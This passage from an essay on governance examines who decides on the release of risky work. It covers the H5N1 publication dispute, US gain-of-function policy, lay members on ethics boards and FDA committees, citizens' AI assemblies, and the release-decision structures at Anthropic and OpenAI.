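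The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do serious harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to improve surveillance, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe a highly lethal virus that could spread through the air, and that the paper could be misused right away. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

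| | US board, late 2011 | WHO meeting, February 2012 | US board, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' fields | Mainly the life sciences and public health, with some from biodefence and industry and a retired judge | Mainly flu research and public health, with journal editors and a specialist in ethics and law | The same board, with 18 members voting |
| Interests | The NIH funded the studies and ran the board | The authors, their funder and both journals had seats | The NIH also chose the speakers, who included the authors |
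| What they saw | The original papers | Full and redacted papers, and talks by the authors | Revised papers, unpublished field data and a classified briefing |
| Question | Do the risks of publishing the details outweigh the benefits? | What practical arrangements would work for the findings and the viruses? | Should the journals publish the revised papers, and how much of them? |
| Result | Withhold the details, unanimously | Publish in full after a delay, without the support of Keim and Fauci | Publish Kawaoka's paper, unanimously, and Fouchier's after corrections, 12 to 6 |

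### How much membership explains

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP at the time that the Geneva meeting would tilt against restrictions because scientists dominated it and because the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement, adopted the year before, that gives countries supplying flu viruses a share of the benefits. Redacting the papers would have kept results from some of those countries. His explanation fits the difference between the board's advice in December and the WHO meeting's in February.

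It does not fit what happened in March. The board had unanimously opposed publishing the details, but with much the same members it now voted to publish them. The members also split over Fouchier's paper but not over Kawaoka's, although they considered both over the same two days and heard the same speakers. The dissenters explained that Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains. Whatever their biases, the members were responding to what was in the papers.

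The revisions and new data gave board members a reason to change their minds. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he believed the board had come to better understand how his work could help public health. The choice had also changed. In December the board had recommended redaction on the understanding that health agencies would still get the details. By March it was clear that nobody had a legal and practical way to share them, so redaction would have kept them from nearly everyone.

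Invented figures show how much this could matter. Let the benefit of full publication be 1 and the loss from serious misuse be 100. Suppose the chance of misuse is 0.5% after full publication and 0.1% after redaction, and that redaction preserves 80% of the benefit if health agencies can get the details but only 30% if they can't. On these figures, redaction with sharing is worth about 0.70, full publication 0.50, and redaction without sharing 0.20. A panel could therefore recommend redaction in December and full publication in March, after learning that the details couldn't be shared, without changing its values or its estimate of the danger. A member who put the chance of misuse after full publication above about 0.8% would still choose redaction. The six dissenters may have reasoned this way, since they thought Fouchier's paper was much easier to misuse.

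The mandates differed as well. The US board was meant to consider misuse, while the WHO had asked its participants for a workable solution and left wider concerns for a later meeting. Membership may still have influenced the result in Geneva, but measuring how much would have required asking the WHO's participants the board's question, with the same papers and options.

### Osterholm's complaint about the witnesses

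Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official the board reported to, that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought the NIH had wanted a way out of its dilemma more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. The letter leaked, and CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised it. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, but it also reported the NIH's reply at length.

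Osterholm complained that the experts who briefed the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He said he had tried and failed to get senior flu researchers from outside that line of work invited. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces a comment from one of them, an unnamed virologist who thought some outspoken colleagues were understating how much full publication would help an imitator. The virologist had no firm view on the best policy but worried about "a rush to judgment" among flu researchers.

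Osterholm also objected that nobody from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Organization for Animal Health had spoken about tracking the virus in poultry. Officials at both had told him that without a lot more money for surveillance, the new data would change little in most affected countries. He called the security briefing incomplete and useless, partly because it ignored the danger of careless researchers repeating the work in poorly protected laboratories.

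Patterson answered point by point in a letter described in CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the NIH had sent members a draft agenda a week before the meeting and had found no comments from Osterholm and no suggestions of experts to invite. She also wrote that the board's own members were impartial experts and had discussed the danger of imitation at length, that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the security briefing thorough. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her denial that the NIH wanted any "right answer".

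Her reply is strongest on procedure, since a member who sees a draft agenda and says nothing has a weaker complaint afterwards. It is less convincing about the witnesses. The WHO official came from an organisation whose own meeting had already favoured publication, and an American agriculture official is a poor substitute for someone who tracks the virus in Indonesian poultry. The members' impartiality doesn't settle the matter either, because impartial members who all rely on the same one-sided witnesses can still err in the same direction. Osterholm wanted independent advice on how easily someone could misuse the paper, which was also the question that divided the majority from the dissenters.

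Ehrlich, the retired judge, had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and she said that the letter raised "very valid points". Five other members voted the same way, so little can be concluded from one nonexpert's vote. Osterholm was asking for disinterested specialists and never suggested seating members of the public.

### Who was missing

As far as the published descriptions show, none of the three meetings included ordinary citizens or anyone representing poultry farmers, who would have handled sick birds, or nurses, who would have treated the first patients in a pandemic. Health officials from affected countries attended the Geneva meeting, but the US board voted without any foreign members, even though a pandemic would have spread to other countries.

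Sandman criticised this at the time. He told CIDRAP that "How safe is safe enough?" was a question about values for society to answer, and that scientists with "a horse in the race" should not answer it alone. He also feared that the organisers would try to educate the public out of its worries after the experts had decided.

He had some grounds for that fear. Participants at the WHO meeting wanted a communications plan to explain "the rationale for their publication" before the papers came out, which assumed the papers would be published. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, supported the delay because the public had been through "a great scare" that needed attention. The WHO promised a later discussion of the social questions, but *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the beginning of May, less than three months after the Geneva meeting.

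Nobody can say what a broader panel would have advised. Its lay members would have had to rely on specialists to judge whether Fouchier's virus was both lethal and airborne, and the specialists disagreed. But the lay members could have said how much extra risk they would accept for better surveillance, and asked what use its warnings would be in countries that could not afford to act on them.

### From judging papers to judging experiments

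The board complained in March 2012 that it had seen the problem far too late, after the experiments were finished and the papers written. That same week, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to regularly review federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy extended the reviews to universities and other research institutions. In October 2014 the government also stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after issuing guidance on how to review such experiments.

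In 2024 the government replaced these arrangements with a single, short-lived policy. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency sent to researchers in May and June 2025 to carry out the order.

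The current U.S. policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

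Projects that might exceed the limit go to a new review body, which federal agencies must set up by October 18, 2026. Its members will be officials and specialists in more than a dozen listed areas, including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. That range appears wider than the bird flu board's, but no places are reserved for lay citizens or people who live near the laboratories. Each research institution must also have a committee of at least five life scientists. The policy encourages institutions to add members of the local community but does not require it. The rules for recombinant DNA made outside members compulsory in 1978.

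The new body will publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This would not have satisfied Osterholm, who had complained about the witnesses. The researcher applying for funding and the institution's committee will write the assessment of risks and benefits. The body will start from that document, although it can ask for more information. It will normally have 90 days to make a recommendation, and the funding agency will make the final decision.

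A project goes to the body only if relevant experts judge its outcome to be more than "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy sets no numerical threshold, so in practice specialists will decide which risks are too small for anyone else to review. As a check, the body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless.

These reviews cover experiments that have not yet begun. For a finished paper, the policy only suggests that journals consider their own procedures for sensitive manuscripts, and directs institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. It does not name a panel to judge a disputed paper or provide a way to share redacted details with the people who need them. It also does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, or most purely computational work, though the White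 House will convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI overlap. If a laboratory outside these rules produced another result like those of 2011, the editors who received it would have no better way to decide whether to publish it than editors had then.

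## What nonexperts do when they are given a seat

The bird flu meetings give no evidence of how ordinary citizens behave on a panel, but other panels do. For decades American universities and hospitals have had to put outsiders on some of their committees, and researchers have recorded the meetings and interviewed the members. The US government seats consumers and patients on the committees that advise it about new drugs. A few research teams have brought citizens together to discuss AI.

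### What US rules require

A researcher who wants to run a federally funded study on human volunteers usually needs permission from an ethics board, which US regulations call an institutional review board. A refusal by the board is binding. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every board to have at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific. At least one member must also have no other connection with the institution, personally or through close family.

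These requirements are easy to meet. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) note in *The Silent Majority* that a board needs only five members, although some surveys have found an average of 15 or more. An NIH office has decided that one person can fill both places, though Klitzman argues in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that this may defeat the purpose of the rule. A board of five or 15 can therefore obey the law with a single outsider. According to the National Academies, two national advisory bodies have recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of each board, which would mean at least two members out of five or four out of 15.

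The seat for a nonscientist and the seat for an outsider guard against different problems. A nonscientist such as the hospital's own chaplain still has reasons to want the hospital's research to go ahead. A retired biologist from another university has no such reason, but will probably read an application much as the other scientists do. Klitzman complains that most earlier studies counted both kinds of member together, which makes it hard to tell whether independence or lack of training explains what these members do.

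Institutions that work with recombinant DNA under the NIH's guidelines also need a biosafety committee. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) lists a minimum of five members, at least two of them from outside the institution. Under the guidelines, as quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, those two should represent the surrounding community's interest in its health and environment. They don't have to be nonexperts, so a retired virologist who lives near the laboratory could qualify. The Cambridge board of 1976, by contrast, deliberately excluded working biologists.

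The recorded meetings described below are all of ethics boards. They are an imperfect comparison for a release panel because ethics boards mostly weigh risks to volunteers, while a release panel weighs risks to people who have not consented.

### Who speaks at an ethics board

Ethics boards usually assign each application to one or more members, who study it closely and lead the discussion. The others can join in but have less reason to prepare, so how much a member says depends partly on whether the board assigned them the application.

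For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues taped 17 board meetings at large medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 community members (those with no other tie to the institution) and 152 other members and staff.

Community members were seldom the primary reviewer, and in interviews they said they were hesitant to take on the job. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. But they played a markedly greater part in the discussion when they had no assigned role. This is probably because a reviewer has to present the scientific case for a study, while anyone can ask whether a patient would understand the form.

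The subjects community members raised fit that explanation. As reviewers, they were more likely than others to ask about confidentiality. When they weren't reviewing, they focused more on what the consent form told volunteers. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members gave the board a nonscientific view of the study more than they represented the community.

Candilis and colleagues analysed meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centres that receive the most NIH money, and found that primary reviewers and chairs contributed a great deal and the other members little. Most of those quiet members were presumably scientists, so the science, or the scientists, may not be the reason community members sometimes said little. They suggest that smaller boards might do the work equally well. That may be right about scientists who duplicate one another, but cutting a board to its legal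 minimum could also cut its outsiders to one, and by Lidz's account outsiders were useful precisely when they were not reviewing.

These studies measured talk, which isn't the same as influence. A single question about who can see patients' records may change a study more than ten minutes of discussion about the dose. Members had to consent to the recordings, so they may have behaved better than usual. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a lack of discussion sometimes means only that an application is straightforward. It also warns that an attendance list doesn't prove that the required members had a voice, because a few people often dominate through authority, expertise or personality.

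### The consent form as a nonexpert's job

Consent forms come up in nearly every study of these members. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* describes a survey answered by about 25 nonscientists on the NIH's own ethics boards. Nearly three-quarters of them considered the consent form their main duty.

One chair told Klitzman that a doctor reading the form knows what all the words mean, and so finds it very hard to imagine being someone with a sixth-grade education who has to decide whether to sign. Lack of training is therefore a qualification for this task, and adding more doctors could not replace it, because they would all find the form clear.

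Some boards use their community members for little beyond editing the consent form. Others let them lead the review of a whole study, and one of Klitzman's interviewees said his board generally avoids making a physician or scientist the primary reviewer. So community members' narrow role on many boards is partly the board's choice. That role also brings them in late, because by the time anyone edits the form, the researchers have designed the study and chosen what risks the volunteers will face. Heather Douglas warned against this arrangement, arguing that outsiders should take part while scientists are still making their choices.

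A release panel has no consent form to review, because nobody asks the public to sign anything before a developer publishes a model. The panel would need to find another task that untrained readers do better than trained ones. One might be to read the description of possible harms and say whether the people who would suffer them could recognise their own situation in it.

### Feeling outranked

In *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, Sengupta and Lo (2003) studied 32 nonaffiliated and non-scientist members of 11 boards at leading academic medical institutions. They found that 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more training. Most of the members (72%) held advanced degrees, and they had served on their boards for an average of 8.4 years, so a lack of education or experience probably doesn't explain these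 responses.

That long service makes the 88% harder to interpret. An occasional bad experience in eight years may be a minor complaint. But the survey could also understate the problem, because anyone who found the meetings unbearable had probably already resigned. Klitzman suspects that many outsiders leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed.

Emily Anderson interviewed 16 outside members from 11 institutions and heard similarly mixed accounts. Most said that the other members treated them well and respected them, but many found it intimidating to share a table with professors and scientists (*Be creative in seeking out unaffiliated members*).

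In his own study, Klitzman looked at the same relationship from the other side. He interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009, 39 of whom were chairs, directors or administrators and only one of whom was a nonscientific member. His results are so good evidence of how the people in charge see community members, but weak evidence of how those members feel. The interviewees generally said they valued community members. One experienced administrator told him, "I'm not a scientist or physician, so sometimes I think my questions are stupid," but she didn't believe anyone looked down on her.

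This kind of self-doubt is a problem on a panel that depends on its members to share what only they know, because someone who suspects that her question is stupid may not ask it. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments tended to neglect information that only one member had, even when their members were equals.

### Whom outside members represent

The regulations do not say whom an outside member is supposed to represent, if anyone. The members Anderson interviewed did not know, and neither did many of the board leaders Klitzman spoke to. Boards tended to find these members by word of mouth, which often led to odd choices. One board's community members included a malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. Another community member met the letter of the rule even though she had once run the ethics board's own office and now managed the office of a small research company whose studies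 the same board reviewed.

Choosing someone from the affected group did not always work either. One board relied on an American Indian adviser to help judge research in Indian communities, and later learned that the adviser knew little about the culture. Clergy on another board praised its studies from the pulpit and helped recruit volunteers. The chair was pleased, but Klitzman points out that this is not the intent of the regulations and can create a conflict of interest, because someone who recruits volunteers for a study can no longer judge independently whether it is safe for them.

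How much this matters depends on why outsiders have a seat. If they are there to improve the board's judgment, a law professor who insists on clear consent forms is doing the job, whoever he represents. He is not doing it if outsiders are there because people who bear a risk are owed a say in it, and adding another well-educated professional to a board of them does not make the board fairer. Lidz's conclusion that community members supply a lay view and not a community's view supports the first reason for including them, but offers little support for the second.

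### Consumers, patients and industry on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask an advisory committee for its opinion before deciding whether to approve a drug. These committees are more like a release panel than ethics boards are, because they consider whether a product should reach the public.

According to Urfalino and Costa, an FDA committee normally has 11 members, who serve for four years. One represents consumers, and another represents the drug industry and cannot vote. The FDA can add specialists in the disease concerned, so usually between 6 and 18 people vote. A meeting generally lasts a day and opens with presentations by the agency's staff and the drug company.

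Patients gained a seat on FDA advisory committees because of AIDS. The agency began to involve them in 1988 through its AIDS coordination office and appointed the first patient representative to a committee within five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*. Accounts differ on whether patients vote. The Milken Institute's *Optimizing FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) calls them temporary, nonvoting members whom the agency recruits as needed. But *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, counts patient representatives among the voters. Practice probably varies by type of committee. The Milken Institute also complains that the charters of the FDA's 33 committees do not define the patient's role or specify when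 a committee should involve one.

Patient and consumer representatives nearly always attend meetings where panels vote. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. A patient representative attended 233 of them and a consumer representative 224, usually one of each. On a panel of twelve where both can vote, they could decide the result only if the ten specialists split evenly, and could force a tie if the specialists split six to four. If the split were more lopsided, they could influence the result only by persuading other members.

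The study of FDA advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 does not settle whether nonexperts vote differently from specialists, because it did not account for the effect that nonexpert voters may have had on the recommendations. It found that the FDA followed its committees in most cases and that, when they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. The FDA also consulted committees less often over the period.

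Comparing the votes of patients and specialists on a drug committee would test the effect of membership better than the bird flu meetings do, because the committee's members hear the same presentations on the same day and answer the same question. If patients voted for approval more often, the difference would have to come from the people. It still wouldn't show who was right, since patients might be well informed about the risk and value the benefit more.

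Drug approval gives us a reason to doubt that nonexperts would make a panel more cautious. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its committee had voted no because most members felt that the drug did little. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* describes the agency as under pressure from both industry and desperate patients. Someone with a fatal disease has much to gain from a drug that might work and less to lose than a healthy person. In the threshold formula, the benefit is large relative to the loss, so this person could reasonably accept a high risk. Patients waiting for a medical discovery could accept a high risk for the same reason if they sat on a panel on AI.

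There are also doubts about whose interests these members serve. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports that public interest groups said at an FDA listening session that many consumer seats were empty or went to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. These groups want the seats for people like themselves, so their complaint needs checking, but the rules do allow what they describe. In the study of 234 meetings, at least half of the patient representatives belonged to an advocacy organisation when they attended. Such organisations can give a patient knowledge and confidence, but some take money from drug companies.

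In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of drug company employees to its advisory committees, where the law allows, and give patients and caregivers a larger role. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* explains that the limit may change little because industry members have no vote and a 1997 law requires them to be there. The larger role for patients may also matter less than it seems. KFF Health News reports that the FDA plans to stop asking committees about individual drugs. If it does, patients would have a say only on general questions, such as how to regulate a class of drugs, on which officials said they would still consult committees.

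### Citizens who discuss AI

Ethics boards and drug committees seat a few nonexperts among specialists. In a citizens' assembly, all the members are ordinary people, and the specialists come as witnesses.

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together 40 adults from 21 states by videoconference for eight days. Zhang (2024), whose team organised the assembly, writes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that the team selected participants at random from the US adult population, and that they ranged from college students to retirees and held views from across the political spectrum. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI works and how the law treated it. The participants then considered systems built on four kinds of data: browsing and search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative records.

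The participants saw both benefits and dangers in AI. In medicine, for example, they thought it could help with diagnosis but worried about misdiagnosis and discrimination. More of them held developers and the organisations that deploy AI responsible for harm than blamed individual users. Most wanted government agencies and the courts, not the developers, to decide who was to blame in a particular case. They also came to agree that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct".

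By the end, nearly all participants felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does. This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning, because it measures confidence rather than test performance. Zhang also advocates such assemblies, and eight days of attention might make anyone feel better informed.

Deliberative polls try to measure changes in opinion more carefully. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants briefing material and time to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in 2023 for a forum on generative AI that it ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, including whether they should draw on a user's earlier conversations. Comparing the two surveys can show which opinions changed, but not whether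 they changed because of the arguments, the choice of briefing material or the influence of other participants whose opinions were changing in the same way.

Neither project decided an actual release. Zhang's assembly discussed kinds of system rather than a particular product, and no developer had to follow its conclusions. Meta's forum advised the company on product design, but Meta kept the power to decide. The table compares the participants' position with that of nonexperts on older bodies.

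| Body | Places for outsiders or nonexperts | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | At least one nonscientist and one person from outside the institution, who may be the same person | Refuse permission for a study |
| Biosafety committee | At least two people from outside the institution | Refuse permission for laboratory work |
| FDA drug committee | Usually one consumer and one patient | Advise on approval |
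| US Public Assembly on AI | All 40 members | Publish its views |
| Meta's forum with Stanford | All participants | Advise the company |

The nonexpert members with the most power are thus the most heavily outnumbered, and the citizens who meet on their own have no power over a release. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains more broadly that executives and officials are settling the most important questions about AI in private meetings.

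Austin cites polls to show that the public wants something different. In one, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A poll reaches far more people than an assembly, but pollsters can't explain the drawbacks of a delay and then ask people how long a delay they would accept or which risk would justify it. A panel setting a risk threshold would need those answers, and the US assembly's published conclusions don't provide them either.

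### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Critics call a lone outsider on a large board a token, and the obvious remedy is to add more outsiders, as the national bodies that wanted a quarter of the seats for public members proposed. The University of Utah has gone much further. CARE-Q (2025) describes its ethics panel of community members who are neither scientists nor affiliated with the university, so they have no professors beside them to outrank them. Adding public members to an ordinary board could achieve less, because members without an assigned task tend to say little.

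Giving outsiders a definite power may work better. One of the chairs Klitzman interviewed said his board gives extra weight to community members' opinions and postpones a study if the consent form isn't clear. Those members don't need to be eloquent or confident to have an effect, since they only have to say that they don't understand. Lidz's results are a reason not to just give them the same jobs as everyone else, because community members were least active relative to their colleagues when they had to review a study as a scientist would.

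Members ask for training more than anything else. Many get almost none, and one of Klitzman's interviewees recalled being told to do what everyone else was doing. A large institution with about 220 board members had hired a full-time employee to recruit and prepare them. Anderson's interviewees found it useful to watch some meetings before joining, when nobody expected them to speak. These measures are sensible, but the evidence for them is what members said would help, not a comparison of trained and untrained members. Training can also make nonexperts less useful at the task where they help most, noticing when a consent form is unclear, because a teacher who has read the forms for eight years may find them as clear as a doctor does.

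Time and subject seem to matter as well. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* reports that the patient on an advisory board for a clinic's stop-smoking programme used about 6% of the meeting time, close to the medical provider's 7% and well below the administrators' 19%. In the final meeting the patient spoke for about 13 minutes, twice the average. *Using ethnographic approaches to document, evaluate, and facilitate virtual community-engaged implementation research* reports that community partners used 18% and 30% of the time on two boards that advised COVID-19 projects. They said more when the subject was what a project needed to succeed and how to measure that success.

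These boards were set up to involve the community, and nobody on them was defending a product, so a release panel should expect less participation from nonexperts. The groups also differed in size, so it is hard to tell from their shares whether any one person got a fair turn. But the figures suggest that a nonexpert's silence in the first meeting does not mean they have nothing to say, and a panel that meets for only one day will miss what nonexperts would contribute by a fourth meeting.

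Much of what lay members do on a board depends on the specialists. Sengupta said in Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* that a board's culture would change only if its scientists changed how they respond to lay members, and that chairs, who already feel overworked, might not welcome this message. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* proposes the inexpensive check of reading minutes or listening to recordings to see whose voices are missing, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard.

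None of this protects a citizens' assembly from its organisers, who choose the subject, the witnesses and the briefing papers. Michael Osterholm could object to the witnesses at the bird flu board because he knew which virologists were absent, but forty people drawn at random would not know who was missing. The Cambridge board was partly protected because it could hire its own consultants and demand documents from the universities. Having critics of the organisers' choices help pick the witnesses might offer more protection, though they would need to know the field well enough to notice a gap.

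Nonexperts can make specific recommendations. Community members on ethics boards ask for changes to particular sentences, and the Cambridge residents wrote rules on which strain of bacteria to use and how to test it. Both groups had a specific proposal in front of them and the power to delay or shape it. The complaint that citizens produce only vague recommendations is fair to the US assembly, whose members had a broad subject and no decision to make, and agreed on principles that a developer could accept without changing anything. A group of specialists with the same instructions might well have been just as vague.

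## Who decides on AI model releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English, but declined to publish the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse and let researchers at several universities, including specialists in extremism, study the model. These researchers could warn OpenAI, but its staff decided when to release each version.

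Nobody involved in the decision represented the people whom fake text might deceive. OpenAI also couldn't control what other developers released. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model in August, more than two months before OpenAI published the original.

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and offered access through an interface. Toby Shevlane, who has studied how developers share AI models, calls this kind of arrangement "structured access". Who decides inside the company matters more under this arrangement because the developer still controls access after the launch. The large developers have since written down their decision procedures.

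### Anthropic's chain of decisions

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), company experts write a report on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. The report covers what the models can do, how someone could misuse them, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks outside specialists for comments too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of outsiders.

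Ordinarily, then, two people can refuse a release, and both work for the company. They also settle the technical and policy questions together. The policy contains capability thresholds but no risk threshold, so whoever approves the report implicitly sets one.

The board and the trust must both approve the report in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its models adding only a marginal risk to what rivals already pose. A second opinion is sensible here because every company can use that argument at once. However, the policy also leaves judgment calls about how to interpret it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may therefore be the one who decides whether their own decision has to go to the trust.

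Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers for a risk report only when the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the company's conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar. The reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including how a model might mislead its testers, and they may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close relatives there. They have 30 days to publish their comments. Critical comments would embarrass the company but could not stop a release, and they might come too late because Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of one for each model.

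Anthropic originally had only to consult the board and the trust about who these reviewers should be. In a revision of April 29, 2026, it gave the trust the power to approve its choice of reviewers and to ask for an outside review that the policy would not otherwise require (Anthropic, 2026). This deals with part of the problem Michael Osterholm had raised about the bird flu board, where the agency with an interest in the outcome had also picked the witnesses. But it does not make the reviewers more varied, since they must all be specialists in testing AI.

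Anthropic wrote these rules and can change them. It had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, five months after version 3.0. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the trust could in principle lose its veto over a risk report without agreeing to it.

### The trust after the share listing

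Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Years earlier, Anthropic had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give someone without a financial stake power over the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first choose one of five directors and was to choose a majority over time. It also received advance notice of certain important board decisions.

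Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has five seats, and its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Zachary Robinson, a former trustee, was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism when Anthropic announced his departure from the trust. According to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms, and the agreement governing the trust is not public.

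The filing gives the trust general authority to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, counts four of the seven board seats as the trust's. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a weaker trust, which fills three seats outright and nominates someone for the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on it.

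With four seats, the trust could replace a majority of the board over the founders' objections, but with three and a shared say in the seventh, it would need the founders' cooperation when it was most likely to disagree with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Choosing directors also gives the trust only indirect influence over releases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and has to act through the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", because so much depends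 on what five trustees are willing to do.

Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both made their careers outside AI. So Anthropic's structure already includes professionals from other fields, and someone who runs a drug company knows a lot about putting a risky product through review. But the two members may struggle to challenge a technical report written by Anthropic's own experts. They also have no particular claim to speak for the people a bad release would hurt, so adding senior executives from other industries broadens a panel only in professional experience.

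### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also normally leaves the decision to its chief executive. Stokel-Walker describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Nothing in Anthropic's policy quite matches this power. OpenAI agreed to it in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Because the agreement is with a public official, OpenAI can't drop the committee's veto as easily as it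 could revise an internal policy.

The committee's independence is harder to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote. Both men are specialists, which should help them question the advisory group's technical work, but it also means they probably learned about AI risk from much the same people and papers.

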